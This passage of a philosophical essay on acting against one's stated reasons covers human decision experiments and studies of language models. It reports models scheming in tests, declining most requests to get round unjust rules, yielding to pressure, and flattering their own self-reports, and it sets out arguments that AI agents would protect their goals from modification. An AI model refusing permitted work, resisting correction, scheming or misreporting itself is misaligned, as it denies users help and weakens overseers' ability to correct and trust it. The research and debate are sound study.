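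### Why the experiments disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from whom each study counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck studied only people who had accepted an axiom and then broken it. Herweg and colleagues also counted people who had never accepted it. When they reran their analysis without those people, the share of clear violations that were intentional fell from 45% to 13% for dominance, from 73% to 43% for transitivity, from 75% to 45% for consistency, and from 91% to 63% for branch independence.

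Which count is right depends on the question. Someone asking whether an axiom is a good standard for everybody should include people who reject it, and Herweg and colleagues fairly object that leaving them out favours the axiom. But a person who rejects a rule and breaks it is not in conflict with her own stated reasons, so the lower figures are the relevant ones for whether a disposition survives such a conflict. Even these include only people who settled the matter one way or the other. Anyone who still accepted the axiom at the end and still broke it, like the smoker who acts against her own verdict, falls outside both of Herweg's classes.

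The results also differ from one axiom to another. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data, correcting for some subjects and axioms contributing far more conflicts than others. For each axiom, they tested whether people changed their choices to fit it more often than to fit its reversal, and found a reliable difference only for transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives.

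This does not establish that people regard violations of the other four as correct. Subjects changed their choices in 79% of their conflicts with the consistency axiom, as high a rate as for any rule. But few people had accepted the reversed version, which left only seven conflicts for comparison, so the comparison could easily miss a real difference. The evidence is stronger for independence, because the large online sample also showed no difference.

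Bayle and colleagues then ran a new experiment with 451 people in the United States, testing only independence of irrelevant alternatives. On average, people who had accepted the axiom and broken it changed their choices to follow it in 21% of their conflicts, compared with 7% for the reversed rule. This confirms the direction of Nielsen and Rehbeck's result, but the effect is much smaller than in the laboratory. About half of the new sample had also accepted the reversed rule, under which a person who picks A from three options must reject A when one of the others is removed. It is hard to believe that they understood this rule and wanted to follow it, so many were probably not paying close attention.

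Bayle and colleagues suggest that complexity explains the pattern. Transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives involve simple lotteries. Dominance, independence and branch independence involve combining one lottery with another, which people find difficult, so they may not see their violation even when someone points it out. This would be a failure of receptivity, which a clearer explanation might fix. But Bayle and colleagues also say that people who violate independence are better understood as rejecting the axiom. The two explanations are hard to reconcile, because a person has to understand a rule to reject it. Neither experiment was designed to distinguish between them.

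Comparing the German experiment with Nielsen and Rehbeck's gives some evidence that people keep violating the principle partly because they don't understand it. The German experiment explained the principle using each subject's own choices, and just over half of the violators then followed it. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory, where people saw the axiom only as a general rule, subjects changed about a third of their choices to fit it. The lotteries and subjects differed too, so we cannot be sure that the explanation made the difference. Nor can a lack of understanding account for the people who had followed the principle but began to violate it after reading Allais's argument.

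Some of the disagreement about transitivity remains. Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects changed two-thirds of their intransitive choices to fit, and the Cornell students revised 72.9% of theirs. Among Herweg's subjects who had accepted transitivity at the start, clear violations divided almost evenly between mistakes and intentions. The lotteries may be responsible. In two of the three transitivity tests in the Ohio experiment one option was plainly better than the rest, so anyone who broke the rule had probably slipped. Herweg and colleagues used choices like these:

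| | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| B | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| C | €9 | €9 | €9 |

Someone might choose B over A to avoid missing €14 in the middle column, C over B to avoid ending up with €3, and A over C to avoid missing €24. There is a reason for each choice, but together the choices form a cycle. A person who chose for these reasons still has them after seeing the cycle, unlike a person who chose by mistake, who has no reason to defend her choice. No experiment has yet given both kinds of lottery to the same people using the same procedure, which would be the obvious way to find out how much this difference matters.

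### Whether the stated reasons were holding the choice in place

In all three of the experiments that let people accept or reject a rule, accepting the rule did not make people more likely to follow it. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory experiment, subjects broke the axioms they had accepted in 30% of cases and those they had not accepted in 24%. The figures were 41% and 39% in Herweg's study, and 18% and 19% in the new experiment by Bayle and colleagues. None of these differences is statistically reliable.

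So the rule does not seem to have produced the lottery choices. This may be why people so often keep their choices when shown a conflict. Refuting a person's reason should affect her choice if she chooses because of that reason, but it can leave the choice unchanged if other causes produced it and she merely attached the reason to it. Two lines of research on moral opinions test this more directly.

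The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, with Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy, interviewed 30 students for *Moral Dumbfounding* (2000), a famous paper that was never published in a journal. In its best-known story, a brother and sister called Julie and Mark decide to have sex while travelling together. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. The interviewer asked each student whether this was wrong, then argued against every reason the student gave. For example, the interviewer answered concerns about birth defects by pointing to the contraception, and concerns about harm to the siblings by pointing out that neither was hurt.

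Many students ran out of reasons but kept their judgement. Some said they knew that what Julie and Mark did was wrong but could not explain why. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding and took it as evidence that people usually reach moral judgements by intuition, then look for reasons to defend them. The students were better at giving reasons in a dilemma about a man who steals a drug to save his dying wife, which had considerations on both sides. If Haidt is right, the students' judgement of Julie and Mark never depended on the reasons they gave, which would explain why they kept it after those reasons failed.

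Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman challenged this in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (2015). They pointed out that the interviewer had refuted the students' reasons only if the students believed the story. Many of their own subjects did not accept that siblings could have sex without risking harm to themselves or their relationship. Others condemned incest as wrong in itself, an objection that reassurance about contraception doesn't address. After excluding people with either sort of reason, they found almost nobody who was dumbfounded.

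The first objection is a good one. A sensible person might doubt that such an episode would do no harm, and an author's stipulation that it did none is not evidence. Someone who thinks drunk driving is wrong does not change her mind on hearing that one driver got home safely. The second objection is less decisive. "Incest is wrong in itself" may be a principle the person has long held, or it may be her verdict on Julie and Mark in more general words. We could find out by asking her about other cases the principle covers. If she condemns a couple who discover late in a happy marriage that they are half-siblings, she is probably applying a principle; if not, she has a narrower one in mind, or none.

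In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg describe how they used a conjuring trick to study this question in Sweden. They asked 160 people to fill in a two-page survey on a clipboard, marking how far they agreed with moral statements. Some people rated general principles, and others rated current issues, such as whether governments should monitor e-mail and internet traffic to fight crime and terrorism. When a person turned the page, a patch carrying two statements stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing reversed versions beneath it. Someone who had agreed that the monitoring should be allowed now appeared to have agreed that it should be forbidden. The experimenter then asked people to read some of their answers aloud and explain them.

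Most of the reversals went unnoticed, and 69% of the participants accepted at least one of the two. On at least one of the altered statements, 53% argued clearly for the opposite of their original opinion. Hall and colleagues call this effect choice blindness, because people don't notice that the choice they are defending is not the one they made.

The people who did this gave reasons for the opposite of their first answer, so those reasons cannot have produced it. Refuting them would not affect whatever had led these people to tick the box. We should also be careful about the explanations in the lottery experiments. When a Cornell student says that she chose differently because the situations were different, she may be reporting why she did it, or she may have only just thought of that explanation.

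The experiment is limited because marking a number on a survey in a park commits a person to very little, and some participants may have had no settled opinion about internet monitoring before someone asked. It would be more surprising if a doctor who had refused for years to perform abortions failed to notice that her answer had been changed to support them. Nearly a third of the participants caught both changes, and their original opinions evidently persisted. Hall and colleagues also changed only the record of what people had said. They did not test whether a person who had argued for internet monitoring in the park would later vote for it.

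## What do language models do when their behaviour conflicts with their stated reasons?

Language models readily produce reasons for their choices. Researchers can ask the same model for its reasons and its choices thousands of times, so mismatches between the two are easy to find, though they are harder to interpret.

A model may condemn lying in one conversation and lie in another. This shows only a gap between its statements and its behaviour, because a model normally carries no memory between conversations and so did not have its objection in view when it lied. It may be like the one-mile altruist, who has never compared his giving with his beliefs. To show that the disposition persists, the reason must be in the model's context (the text it can draw on while it writes), and the model must act against it anyway. The model would then be like the smoker.

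### Gaps between statement and behaviour

*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (December 2025) compared models' reports of their own altruism with their choices. The gap varied a good deal from model to model. Grok-4-fast chose altruistically 56% of the time, about 33 percentage points below its self-report, while Claude-3.5-sonnet did so 85% of the time, 5 points above its self-report.

Yang (2025), in *The Seeds of Scheming*, asked 11 models whether, all things considered, scheming is the best course of action. OpenAI defines scheming as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing some other agenda. All 11 models rejected it, yet four of them (o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4) had been included in an earlier study by OpenAI and Apollo Research that found behaviour consistent with scheming in controlled tests. Yang calls this akrasia, but it shows only a gap between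 general verdicts and behaviour, because a model that rejects scheming in general could still judge it best in the test situation. Similarly, a man who thinks lying is wrong may judge it best to lie to a murderer who asks where his friend is hiding, and doing so would not be akratic.

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared the justifications and choices that 13 models gave in six moral dilemmas, including the one about the man who steals a drug for his dying wife. A grading model placed each justification on Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment to universal principles. It put 86% of the replies in the top two stages, which about a fifth of human adults reach. Justifications and choices mostly went together, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4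 Scout, gave high-stage justifications for choices that the grading matched with a lower stage.

A choice that flatly contradicted the reason given for it would come close to persistence. However, Kohlberg graded people's reasons, not their decisions, because someone at any stage might decide to steal the drug or not to. A choice classed as lower-stage therefore need not contradict a higher-stage reason for it, so this study shows at most a gap between the two.

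Models' stated reasons may also be unstable. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) tested three small models, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Each model answered three differently framed questions about one moral scenario from the standpoint of a single school of ethics. Software and human annotators translated the answers into logical formulas and compared them in pairs. The contradiction rate was near zero for some schools and scenarios and reached 78% for others. The study compares statements only with each other, so it does not show whether models' behaviour conflicts with their stated reasons, or whether that behaviour persists when they are shown the conflict. But if a model's stated principle changes with the framing, no behaviour could agree with every version of it.

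In the most capable models, statements and decisions are more consistent with each other than these results suggest. Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked only whether treating models as if they have beliefs helps predict what they will do. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, playing the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social-science experiments. For each case, a model answered 16 questions, some about how probable something was and others about what to decide, such as whether to test the patient.

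For each case, Smolin and Wilder used one kind of answer to infer a number, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, and then used that number to predict the other kind of answer. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So a capable model that says a patient probably has kidney disease will usually recommend the test. Weaker models did much worse. The capable models' results are evidence against a general split between what models say and what they do, but they concern beliefs about facts, and models might still fail to act on their moral statements.

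### Putting the reason in front of the model

Yang's paper also introduced the Akrasia Benchmark, a set of 132 factual questions such as the capital of France. Each question comes in four versions:

- Baseline asks the question plainly.
- Synonym asks it again in other words.
- Temporal repeats it after a filler passage of about 250 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
- Temptation adds a push towards a wrong answer, such as a remark that many people say London, a decoy option, or the question "It's not Paris, is it?"

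Yang took the questions that a model answered correctly at baseline and counted how often it answered them correctly again. Across four ways of generating replies, the three models in the main results stayed correct 98% to 100% of the time when the question was reworded or came after filler. Under temptation, Qwen2.5 7B stayed correct 96% to 97% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 94% to 96% and Llama 3.1 8B 83% to 88%. Because rewording and filler had so little effect, carelessness alone is unlikely to explain the drop under temptation.

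Yang does not make clear whether the model could still see its first answer. The benchmark therefore shows a gap between the model's first answer and its later one, but may not show that the gap persists once the model can see the conflict. It is also doubtful that a wrong answer is akratic, because a reply of "London" is the model's latest judgement and nothing shows that it still judged Paris to be correct. Yang calls the benchmark preliminary and too easy, and all three models tested date from 2024.

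In *Blind Refusal* (April 2026), Pattison, Manuali and Lazar tested how 18 configurations of models from seven families, including Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4, answered requests for help in getting round a rule. They used another model to write 1,290 such requests. Most included facts showing why the rule should not bind the user: the body that made it had no authority to do so, the rule was unjust or absurd, officials had applied it unfairly, or the user had a compelling reason to break it. A smaller control group involved rules that were just and properly applied.

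The models declined to help in 75.4% of 19,430 replies about defective rules. In some of these replies they refused outright, and in others they offered sympathy or suggested a complaint procedure but did not help with the request. They declined 95.8% of the control requests, so the quality of the rule made some difference. Many requests called for knowledge that someone else could use to do harm, but this risk only partly explains why the models declined, since they also declined 59.6% of the requests that did not call for such knowledge.

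GPT-5.4, acting as a grader, classified 57.5% of the replies about defective rules as discussing whether the rule deserved obedience. Among the replies that declined to help, the share was 56.5%. These figures imply that models declined about 74% of the time when they discussed this question and about 77% of the time when they did not, so discussing it made almost no difference to whether the user got help. Extra reasoning before the reply also made little difference, at least in GPT-5.4, which helped with 9.7% of the requests when it reasoned first and 9.9% when it did not.

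Pattison and colleagues conclude that models' capacity to reason about rules does not determine whether they refuse. This is closer to persistence than Yang's results are, because the reason against the rule is in the context and the model often writes about it. But the grader counted a reply as discussing the matter even if it concluded that the rule was binding, and human reviewers found that the grader counted too many replies. A model might also agree that a rule is unjust but still judge that, all things considered, it should not help strangers break rules when it cannot check their stories. To distinguish this from akrasia, researchers would have to ask each model, in the same conversation, whether it ought to help.

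Grok-4 helped with 58.0% of the requests about defective rules, more than any other model, but it also helped with 33.5% of the requests to get round just rules, so a higher rate of helping does not show better judgement.

### Stating the judgement before acting

Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, got models to state a verdict on the case before them. The preprint (second version, August 2026) covers 12 frontier models, meaning models near the limit of what developers can currently build. They answered questions that nobody can answer reliably, such as whether a share price will be higher in ten trading days. The prompt cast the model as an analyst's assistant that could give a forecast, search the web, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable, and declining was always the right choice.

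| What the model received | How often it gave a forecast |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 6.5% |
| The question and two prices | 14.8% |
| A full panel of market indicators | 54.0% |
| A full panel for a different asset | 3.5% |
| A full panel and an instruction to be thorough and diligent | 47.6% |
| A full panel and an instruction to judge first whether the question was answerable | 10.2% |

The models gave forecasts far more often when shown the panel, but those forecasts scored worse against actual outcomes than answering "50%" every time. In a related experiment, the models gave forecasts about as often when every number on the panel was invented (36.8%) as when the numbers were real (37.6%). They could read such panels, and were right 99.9% of the time when Aggarwal asked questions that a panel did answer, such as whether an indicator was above a certain value.

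When the models had to judge first, they called the outcome irreducibly uncertain 90% of the time with the full panel in view. They then went on to forecast in only 4 of 910 such cases (0.4%) across the bare question and the full panel combined, and in 0.9% of such cases with the full panel alone. Most of the remaining forecasts therefore came from cases in which the model had not called the outcome irreducibly uncertain.

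Without the instruction, Aggarwal's models act in ways that do not reflect a judgement they can make when asked. Once they write the judgement down, this gap almost closes, which is evidence against persistence in this task. The models behave like an altruist who starts sending money farther away as soon as he compares his giving with his beliefs.

However, the instruction may have hinted at the answer as well as bringing out a judgement. The prompt described declining as telling the client that the outcome was "genuinely unpredictable", so a model that had just called the outcome irreducible only had to pick the option with matching words. In pilot runs, Aggarwal found that wording which supplied the safe answer suppressed the effect. The instruction to be diligent shows that a longer prompt is not enough, but it cannot rule out this explanation because it didn't contain such a hint.

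The results also varied greatly between models. On a further set of questions about cryptocurrency, sport and weather, two OpenAI models gave a forecast every time they saw a full panel, Claude Opus 4.8 did so 86.1% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 never did. In the experiment with invented panels, Opus 4.8 gave forecasts for only 12.5% of the real panels and Haiku for 45.8%. Small changes in circumstances seem to greatly affect what these models do.

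Aggarwal then trained a small model on 540 made-up cases, mostly about dice, coins and timers, to decline when nobody could know the answer. The trained model gave no forecasts on the original 40 market questions. But it declined reliably only when the reply format left room for reasoning. Otherwise, it often asked for a web search that could not help, and one run of a variant gave a definite probability for all 48 cryptocurrency and weather questions. The questions differed along with the format, so Aggarwal cannot fully separate their effects. Still, the pattern fits the idea that a model's judgement affects its action mainly when the model can write the judgement down.

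*MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models act on what they know about their own abilities, gives a less hopeful result. Models whose self-knowledge was better than chance failed to act on it in 56.2% of cases in the subjects where they were weak. Putting this self-knowledge into the prompt did not solve the problem, which is some evidence that the disposition persists even when the relevant information is in context. An external system that routed questions according to the model's scores cut failures by 76%. It may matter that the models in *MIRROR* received information about themselves, which they could fail to apply to a particular question, while Aggarwal's models wrote a verdict on the question itself.

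### Giving way to pressure

Anyone who points out a conflict to a model also puts some pressure on it to change. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (June 2026), Kim and Flanigan studied pressure by itself. They collected 972,000 replies from nine 2024 and 2025 models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama and Qwen. Each model answered factual and moral questions with two options, then answered again when told, without any argument, that experts or most people favoured one option. That option was sometimes the one the benchmark counts as right and sometimes the other.

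| Questions | Right answers dropped after a misleading push | Wrong answers dropped after a helpful push |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 31.8% | 40.2% |
| Moral | 37.1% | 36.8% |
| Moral, with step-by-step reasoning | 50.7% | 51.0% |
| Moral, with an instruction to judge independently | 16.3% | 17.2% |

Changing an answer under pressure is different from responding to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza varied the reasons, whereas Kim and Flanigan in effect kept the pressure the same and varied whether it favoured the better answer. On factual questions, the models yielded somewhat more often when the pressure favoured the better answer, so the merits of the answer had some influence. On moral questions the direction made no difference, so knowing which answer was better did not help predict whether a model would change its answer. An expert's opinion can be a reason to change one's mind, but a model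 that defers to every claim about experts will adopt whatever view the last speaker attributed to them. Reasoning step by step made the models yield more often in both directions, and an instruction to judge independently made them yield less often in both.

The moral result is weaker evidence than it appears, though, because before any push the models agreed with the benchmark's moral answers only 50.3% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. If a model's first answers are unrelated to the benchmark's labels, pushes against its "right" and "wrong" answers should succeed about equally often, even if the model has sensible moral views that the labels fail to capture. Among answers in which the models were highly confident, Kim and Flanigan found that misleading pushes overturned 41.2% of the moral ones and 19.3% of the factual ones. That suggests moral answers are easier to change,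 but it does not show that models cannot tell a good push from a bad one. A fairer test would use moral questions that models mostly answer as the benchmark does.

Kim and Flanigan's other analysis gives the most direct evidence of persistence. They sorted 500 replies in which a model had reasoned step by step and then yielded to a misleading push. In 34.8% of the factual replies and 16.0% of the moral ones, the model reasoned to the correct conclusion but still gave the answer it was pushed towards, even though its reasoning was in its context. More often, and in 81.6% of the moral replies, the push had distorted the reasoning itself, so the answer agreed with a bad argument. Because all 500 replies were failures, they do not show how often a model that reasons correctly goes on to answer wrongly. The written reasoning may also not be what produced the answer, as with people in the lottery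 experiments.

### Whether a model's statements are about itself

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, September 2026) gives grounds for doubting that a language model is talking about itself when it says it ought to behave differently. Blandfort and Pawar measured behaviour in nine evaluations, including tests of bias, giving way to objections, lying under pressure and misusing tools. They tested six small and medium-sized models and three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), the latter with and without extra reasoning.

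Each evaluation recorded how often a model showed a particular behaviour under different conditions. For example, it might record how often the model abandoned a correct answer in each of several academic subjects when a user objected. Blandfort and Pawar then asked the model to predict these rates and calculated the correlation between its predictions and its behaviour, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

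| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on capable AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

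A model's description of itself was nearly useless for predicting its behaviour. Seeing the test questions improved the predictions, but by just as much when the model was asked about AI agents in general. Asking a model about itself mainly made its answers more flattering, with estimates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower than when it was asked about a generic agent. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer, but it did. The frontier models predicted their own behaviour no more accurately than the smaller ones.

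In some evaluations, the models behaved so similarly that there was little behaviour specific to any one model to predict. They differed widely when acting as agents under a company's policies, but in those evaluations each model was shown only the opening of a long interaction and had to guess the rest. Blandfort and Pawar also trained models on records of the models' own behaviour. This made the models better at predicting the recorded behaviour but also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described their behaviour before training.

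These results suggest that a model's statements about itself may resemble Hare's "inverted-commas" use of "ought". A model that says it would never lie under pressure may only be reporting how AI assistants are supposed to behave. If it then lies, it has broken a standard people hold for assistants, but it may not have broken one of its own.

However, a model's poor forecast of its own behaviour does not prove that its stated standard is borrowed. A smoker may sincerely believe every Sunday that she will quit on Monday, be wrong each time, and still think she ought to quit. Blandfort and Pawar framed some questions as conflicts between a model's stated values, and the answers predicted behaviour only slightly better (0.09). But Aggarwal's models almost always acted on the judgements they wrote about a particular case just before acting, so such judgements may be a much better guide to behaviour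 than general self-descriptions.

### Cycles that may come from several orderings

Conflicts within a model's preferences raise a similar doubt about whose preferences they are. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (September 2026), Chawla, Thompson and Young asked seven open-weight (publicly downloadable) models to compare 50 items in pairs on each of four tasks. Two tasks had factual answers (which city is larger, which isotope has the longer half-life), and two did not (which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit). Each model compared every pair many times, in four wordings and both orders.

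GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. These choices break transitivity, but a model with a single ranking might also produce them through random errors. Chawla and colleagues therefore tested a condition that any single ranking with independent random errors must satisfy. If *p*(A, B) is the share of the time that a model picks A over B, then *p*(A, C) must be at least as large as the larger of *p*(A, B) and *p*(B, C) whenever both are at least one half. The models broke this condition more than chance allows in nearly every combination of model and task, and they still did so when the wording and the order of the items stayed the same.

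A model's preferences can form a cycle across many replies even if each reply follows a consistent ranking. The French philosopher Condorcet showed this for voters in the eighteenth century. Suppose a third of a model's replies follow the ranking A, B, C, another third follow B, C, A, and the rest follow C, A, B. Then A beats B in two-thirds of the replies, B beats C in two-thirds, and C beats A in two-thirds.

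Chawla and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allows up to five rankings and found that it usually predicted new comparisons as well as or better than a single ranking, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and the half-lives. One ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B on the car dilemmas, while DeepSeek-R1 14B needed nearly five. Nobody has yet confirmed by other means that the rankings exist inside the models, and correlated errors could produce similar data. Several rankings also don't always reflect several sets of values. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B seems confused about Denver, which it ranked third among the cities in two of its inferred rankings and forty-first in the main one.

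If the explanation is right, some models that seem to contradict themselves have several rankings that conflict with one another. The time-relative Tuesday man raised a similar problem, since his Monday and Tuesday selves conflict. A critic who shows a model its cycle may be showing it choices that came from rankings other than the one it is using now. One could test this by putting a model's choices of A over B and B over C into a single conversation and then asking it to choose between A and C. If one ranking governs the whole conversation, the model should choose A.

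### Letting a model revise either side

Nielsen and Rehbeck showed their subjects where their choices had broken a rule they had accepted, and let them change either the rule or the choices. None of these studies does the same with a model. *MIRROR* comes closest by putting a model's self-knowledge into the prompt, but it measures whether the model acts on that knowledge, not which side of a conflict it would give up. Aggarwal's models stated their judgement before making any choice, so they had no earlier choice to defend or correct.

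Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run, and researchers could describe each conflict to the model in neutral words. Controls would matter more than they do with people, because many models change their answers whenever someone objects. Researchers would need to include absurd rules, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did, and question some choices that were already consistent, as Benjamin and colleagues did with their students. A model that revised its answers just as often in those cases would only be deferring to the researchers.

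Researchers would also have to repeat the choices in a new conversation. The Cornell students kept part of what they had learned for at least two weeks. A model's parameters normally stay the same while people use it, so without a stored record its original tendency would presumably return in full, even if its correction had seemed sincere. Whether the disposition had persisted would then depend on whether it belongs to the model or to the conversation.

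## Do values stay fixed in an agent that can change itself?

A smoker cannot simply decide to stop craving cigarettes. People change such dispositions slowly, through practice or by avoiding temptation. An artificial agent may be able to change its values directly by editing its own code. Writers on artificial intelligence usually conclude that such an agent would leave its values alone, even if other agents thought those values terrible.

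### Gandhi and the pill

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's best-known illustration, someone offers Gandhi, who does not want anyone to be murdered, a pill that will make him want to kill people. In the version told in Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, Gandhi refuses because he expects that he would then commit murders, which he regards as bad. His later self might be quite content with his new wishes, but that does not persuade him to take the pill.

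Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, predicted that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function gives each outcome a number according to how much the agent wants it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, made a similar argument about final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. It will often change its subgoals, though, when they no longer serve its final goals.

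Let *V* measure how good an outcome is by the values the agent has now, and let *E* stand for the expected amount. The agent keeps a disposition if

*E*[*V*(keep it)] ≥ *E*[*V*(change it)].

Values that pass this test are reflectively stable, meaning that the agent would keep them if it examined them and could change them.

The same *V* appears on both sides, so Gandhi judges life after the pill by his current values. If he judged it by the values the pill would give him, he might well take it. An agent that scored outcomes this way would accept any pill that left it delighted with whatever happened. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) describes a related problem in a chess robot that keeps a count of its wins. If the robot's goal is to maximize the count, it can raise the number without playing, which would achieve nothing if its goal were to win games.

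The inequality allows an agent to change its values when doing so serves its current values. Omohundro's example is an agent that makes itself value revenge, even at a cost to itself, and shows this to its enemies so that they leave it alone. Bostrom adds that an agent might adopt keeping its word as a final goal so that others will trade with it, or discard a part of its values that takes up memory and will probably never matter.

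A commenter on a post by erratio imagined two people who would gain by trading values. Alex has a talent for painting but cares only about good music, while Beth has a talent for composing but cares only about good paintings. If they swap values, Alex will want to paint and Beth will want to compose, so the world will probably contain more of what each originally cared about. They could also keep their values and agree to work for each other, if each trusted the other to keep doing so.

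Gandhi's choice is easy because he knows what the pill does. Suppose a different pill would make him far more intelligent but might also change his values unpredictably. He thinks he would save 100 more lives if his values survived and cause 1,000 deaths if they did not. If *p* is the chance that they do not survive, he should take the pill when 100(1 − *p*) is greater than 1,000*p*, or when *p* is below 1/11 (about 9%). So an agent may knowingly risk losing its values in order to serve them.

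### Caligula, the Tuesday man, the smoker and the undecided

The coherent Caligula would refuse a pill that made him kind, since he would then cause less suffering. His reasoning has the same form as Gandhi's, so reflective stability is no evidence that an agent's values are good. Caligula would also have reason to avoid anything he expected to make him kinder, such as living for years among gentle people. He might still accept a partial change under threat. If his guards will kill him unless he takes a pill that halves his cruelty, he should take it, because by his standards, half as much torture is better than none.

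His case tests the premise that an agent judges a change only by its present values. Michael Smith would say that a fully rational Caligula would want something else, because rational agents converge in what they want. If Smith is right, the inequality describes a Caligula who is not fully rational, but it may still correctly predict what he will do.

The time-relative Tuesday man would change himself, but his critics would not like the result. Suppose again that he must choose between a pain of 10 on Tuesday and a pain of 1 on Wednesday. On Monday, he knows that his Tuesday self will switch to Wednesday if he can.

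| What he does on Monday | What follows | Cost by Monday's values |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves himself as he is | On Tuesday he switches and suffers 1 on Wednesday | 1 |
| Makes his Tuesday self indifferent too | He goes through with Tuesday's operation and its pain of 10 | 0 |
| Makes himself care about future Tuesdays | He books Wednesday and suffers 1 | 1 |

He would therefore accept up to 1 unit of pain on Monday to make his Tuesday self indifferent, but none to be cured of his indifference. Once he has made the change, he is indifferent to Tuesday pain on Tuesdays as well as on other days. His indifference is now tenseless, so his ranking no longer reverses and the clinic cannot exploit him.

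This case tests the premise that an agent has one set of values to judge by. If the offer came on Tuesday morning, he would judge it by what he cares about on Tuesday, and he would refuse to become indifferent if that committed him to a pain of 10. He might accept if he thought that a pain he did not mind would do him no harm. But he would not cure his indifference on Tuesday either, because the cure would only spare him pain on later Tuesdays, and he does not care about that pain even on a Tuesday.

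The smoker judges that her life would be better without cigarettes, so by her own judgment she should take a pill that ends her craving. But taking the pill is an action, and she may fail to do what she judges best here too. Whether she takes it depends largely on when she gets the chance. In the earlier example of hyperbolic discounting, a person who expects to give in would pay up to 2.6 today for something that would stop her, because that is the difference between the present values of the two rewards. On the tenth day, when the smaller reward has become more attractive, she would pay up to 25 to remove that restraint. The smoker is therefore more likely to cure herself with one permanent dose at breakfast than with a pill she has to take every night after dinner.

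Her case tests the premise that an agent acts on its own judgement. Omohundro in effect assumes this when he defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. An agent that fits this definition never acts against its judgement, so his argument cannot show that every agent that can edit itself would be free of akrasia.

Omohundro also expects a self-improving system to remove its other irrationalities if doing so does not take too many resources. In his example, someone prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and wastes her time and energy driving in circles. Bostrom is more doubtful about the value of removing every inconsistency. An agent with incoherent beliefs can lose money to a clever bookmaker, but one that never bets may lose very little and avoid the effort of making its beliefs coherent. Even if the driver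 wants to break her cycle, she cannot use the inequality to decide which of the three preferences to drop, because it requires a present ranking of outcomes and she does not have one.

The last of the four agents is unsure what it values. Bostrom suggests that people often let their values drift because they don't know precisely what those values are. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* gives the example of someone who believes he wants to outlaw green shoes out of the goodness of his heart. If he could see a printout of all his emotions, he would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and he would change his mind.

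An agent that can change itself can have a good reason to let reflection change its aims. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 60% chance that she really cares about her music and a 40% chance that she really cares about her family. She must give up one for the other, and choosing the right one is worth 10 to her and the wrong one nothing. If she chooses music now, her expected value is 6. If a month of reflection would tell her the answer for certain, her expected value is 10 minus whatever she loses by spending the month that way, so she should reflect as long as that loss is less than 4.

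This calculation assumes that she already has a preference and that reflection will reveal it. Reflection may instead create the preference, as some of the Cornell students said the experimenters' questions had done. Bostrom's example of deciding to have a child is similar. People who are not fond of children may still choose to have one, expecting to love it. He suggests that they may already want to become someone who cares about a child, or may want the experience of being a parent, which includes that love. In either case, the change serves their present values. But a person with no settled view about becoming a parent cannot use the inequality to decide.

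### Intelligence and final goals

Gandhi and Caligula would each keep their values, however well they reasoned about how to act on them. Bostrom generalised the point as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. He allowed for a few exceptions. A very simple mind may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

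Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning. He uses Parfit's Tuesday man to distinguish this from rationality in a fuller sense. Bostrom says Parfit may be right that the man is irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner. The tenseless version would have illustrated this distinction better, because an excellent planner with Parfit's time-relative indifference would foresee that his Tuesday self would undo his arrangements. If he could edit himself, he would not stay time-relative for long.

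The thesis fits Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate anyone without a desire, but Bostrom points out that it does not depend on that view. Even if a belief about what is good can motivate an agent, the agent may have a desire strong enough to override it.

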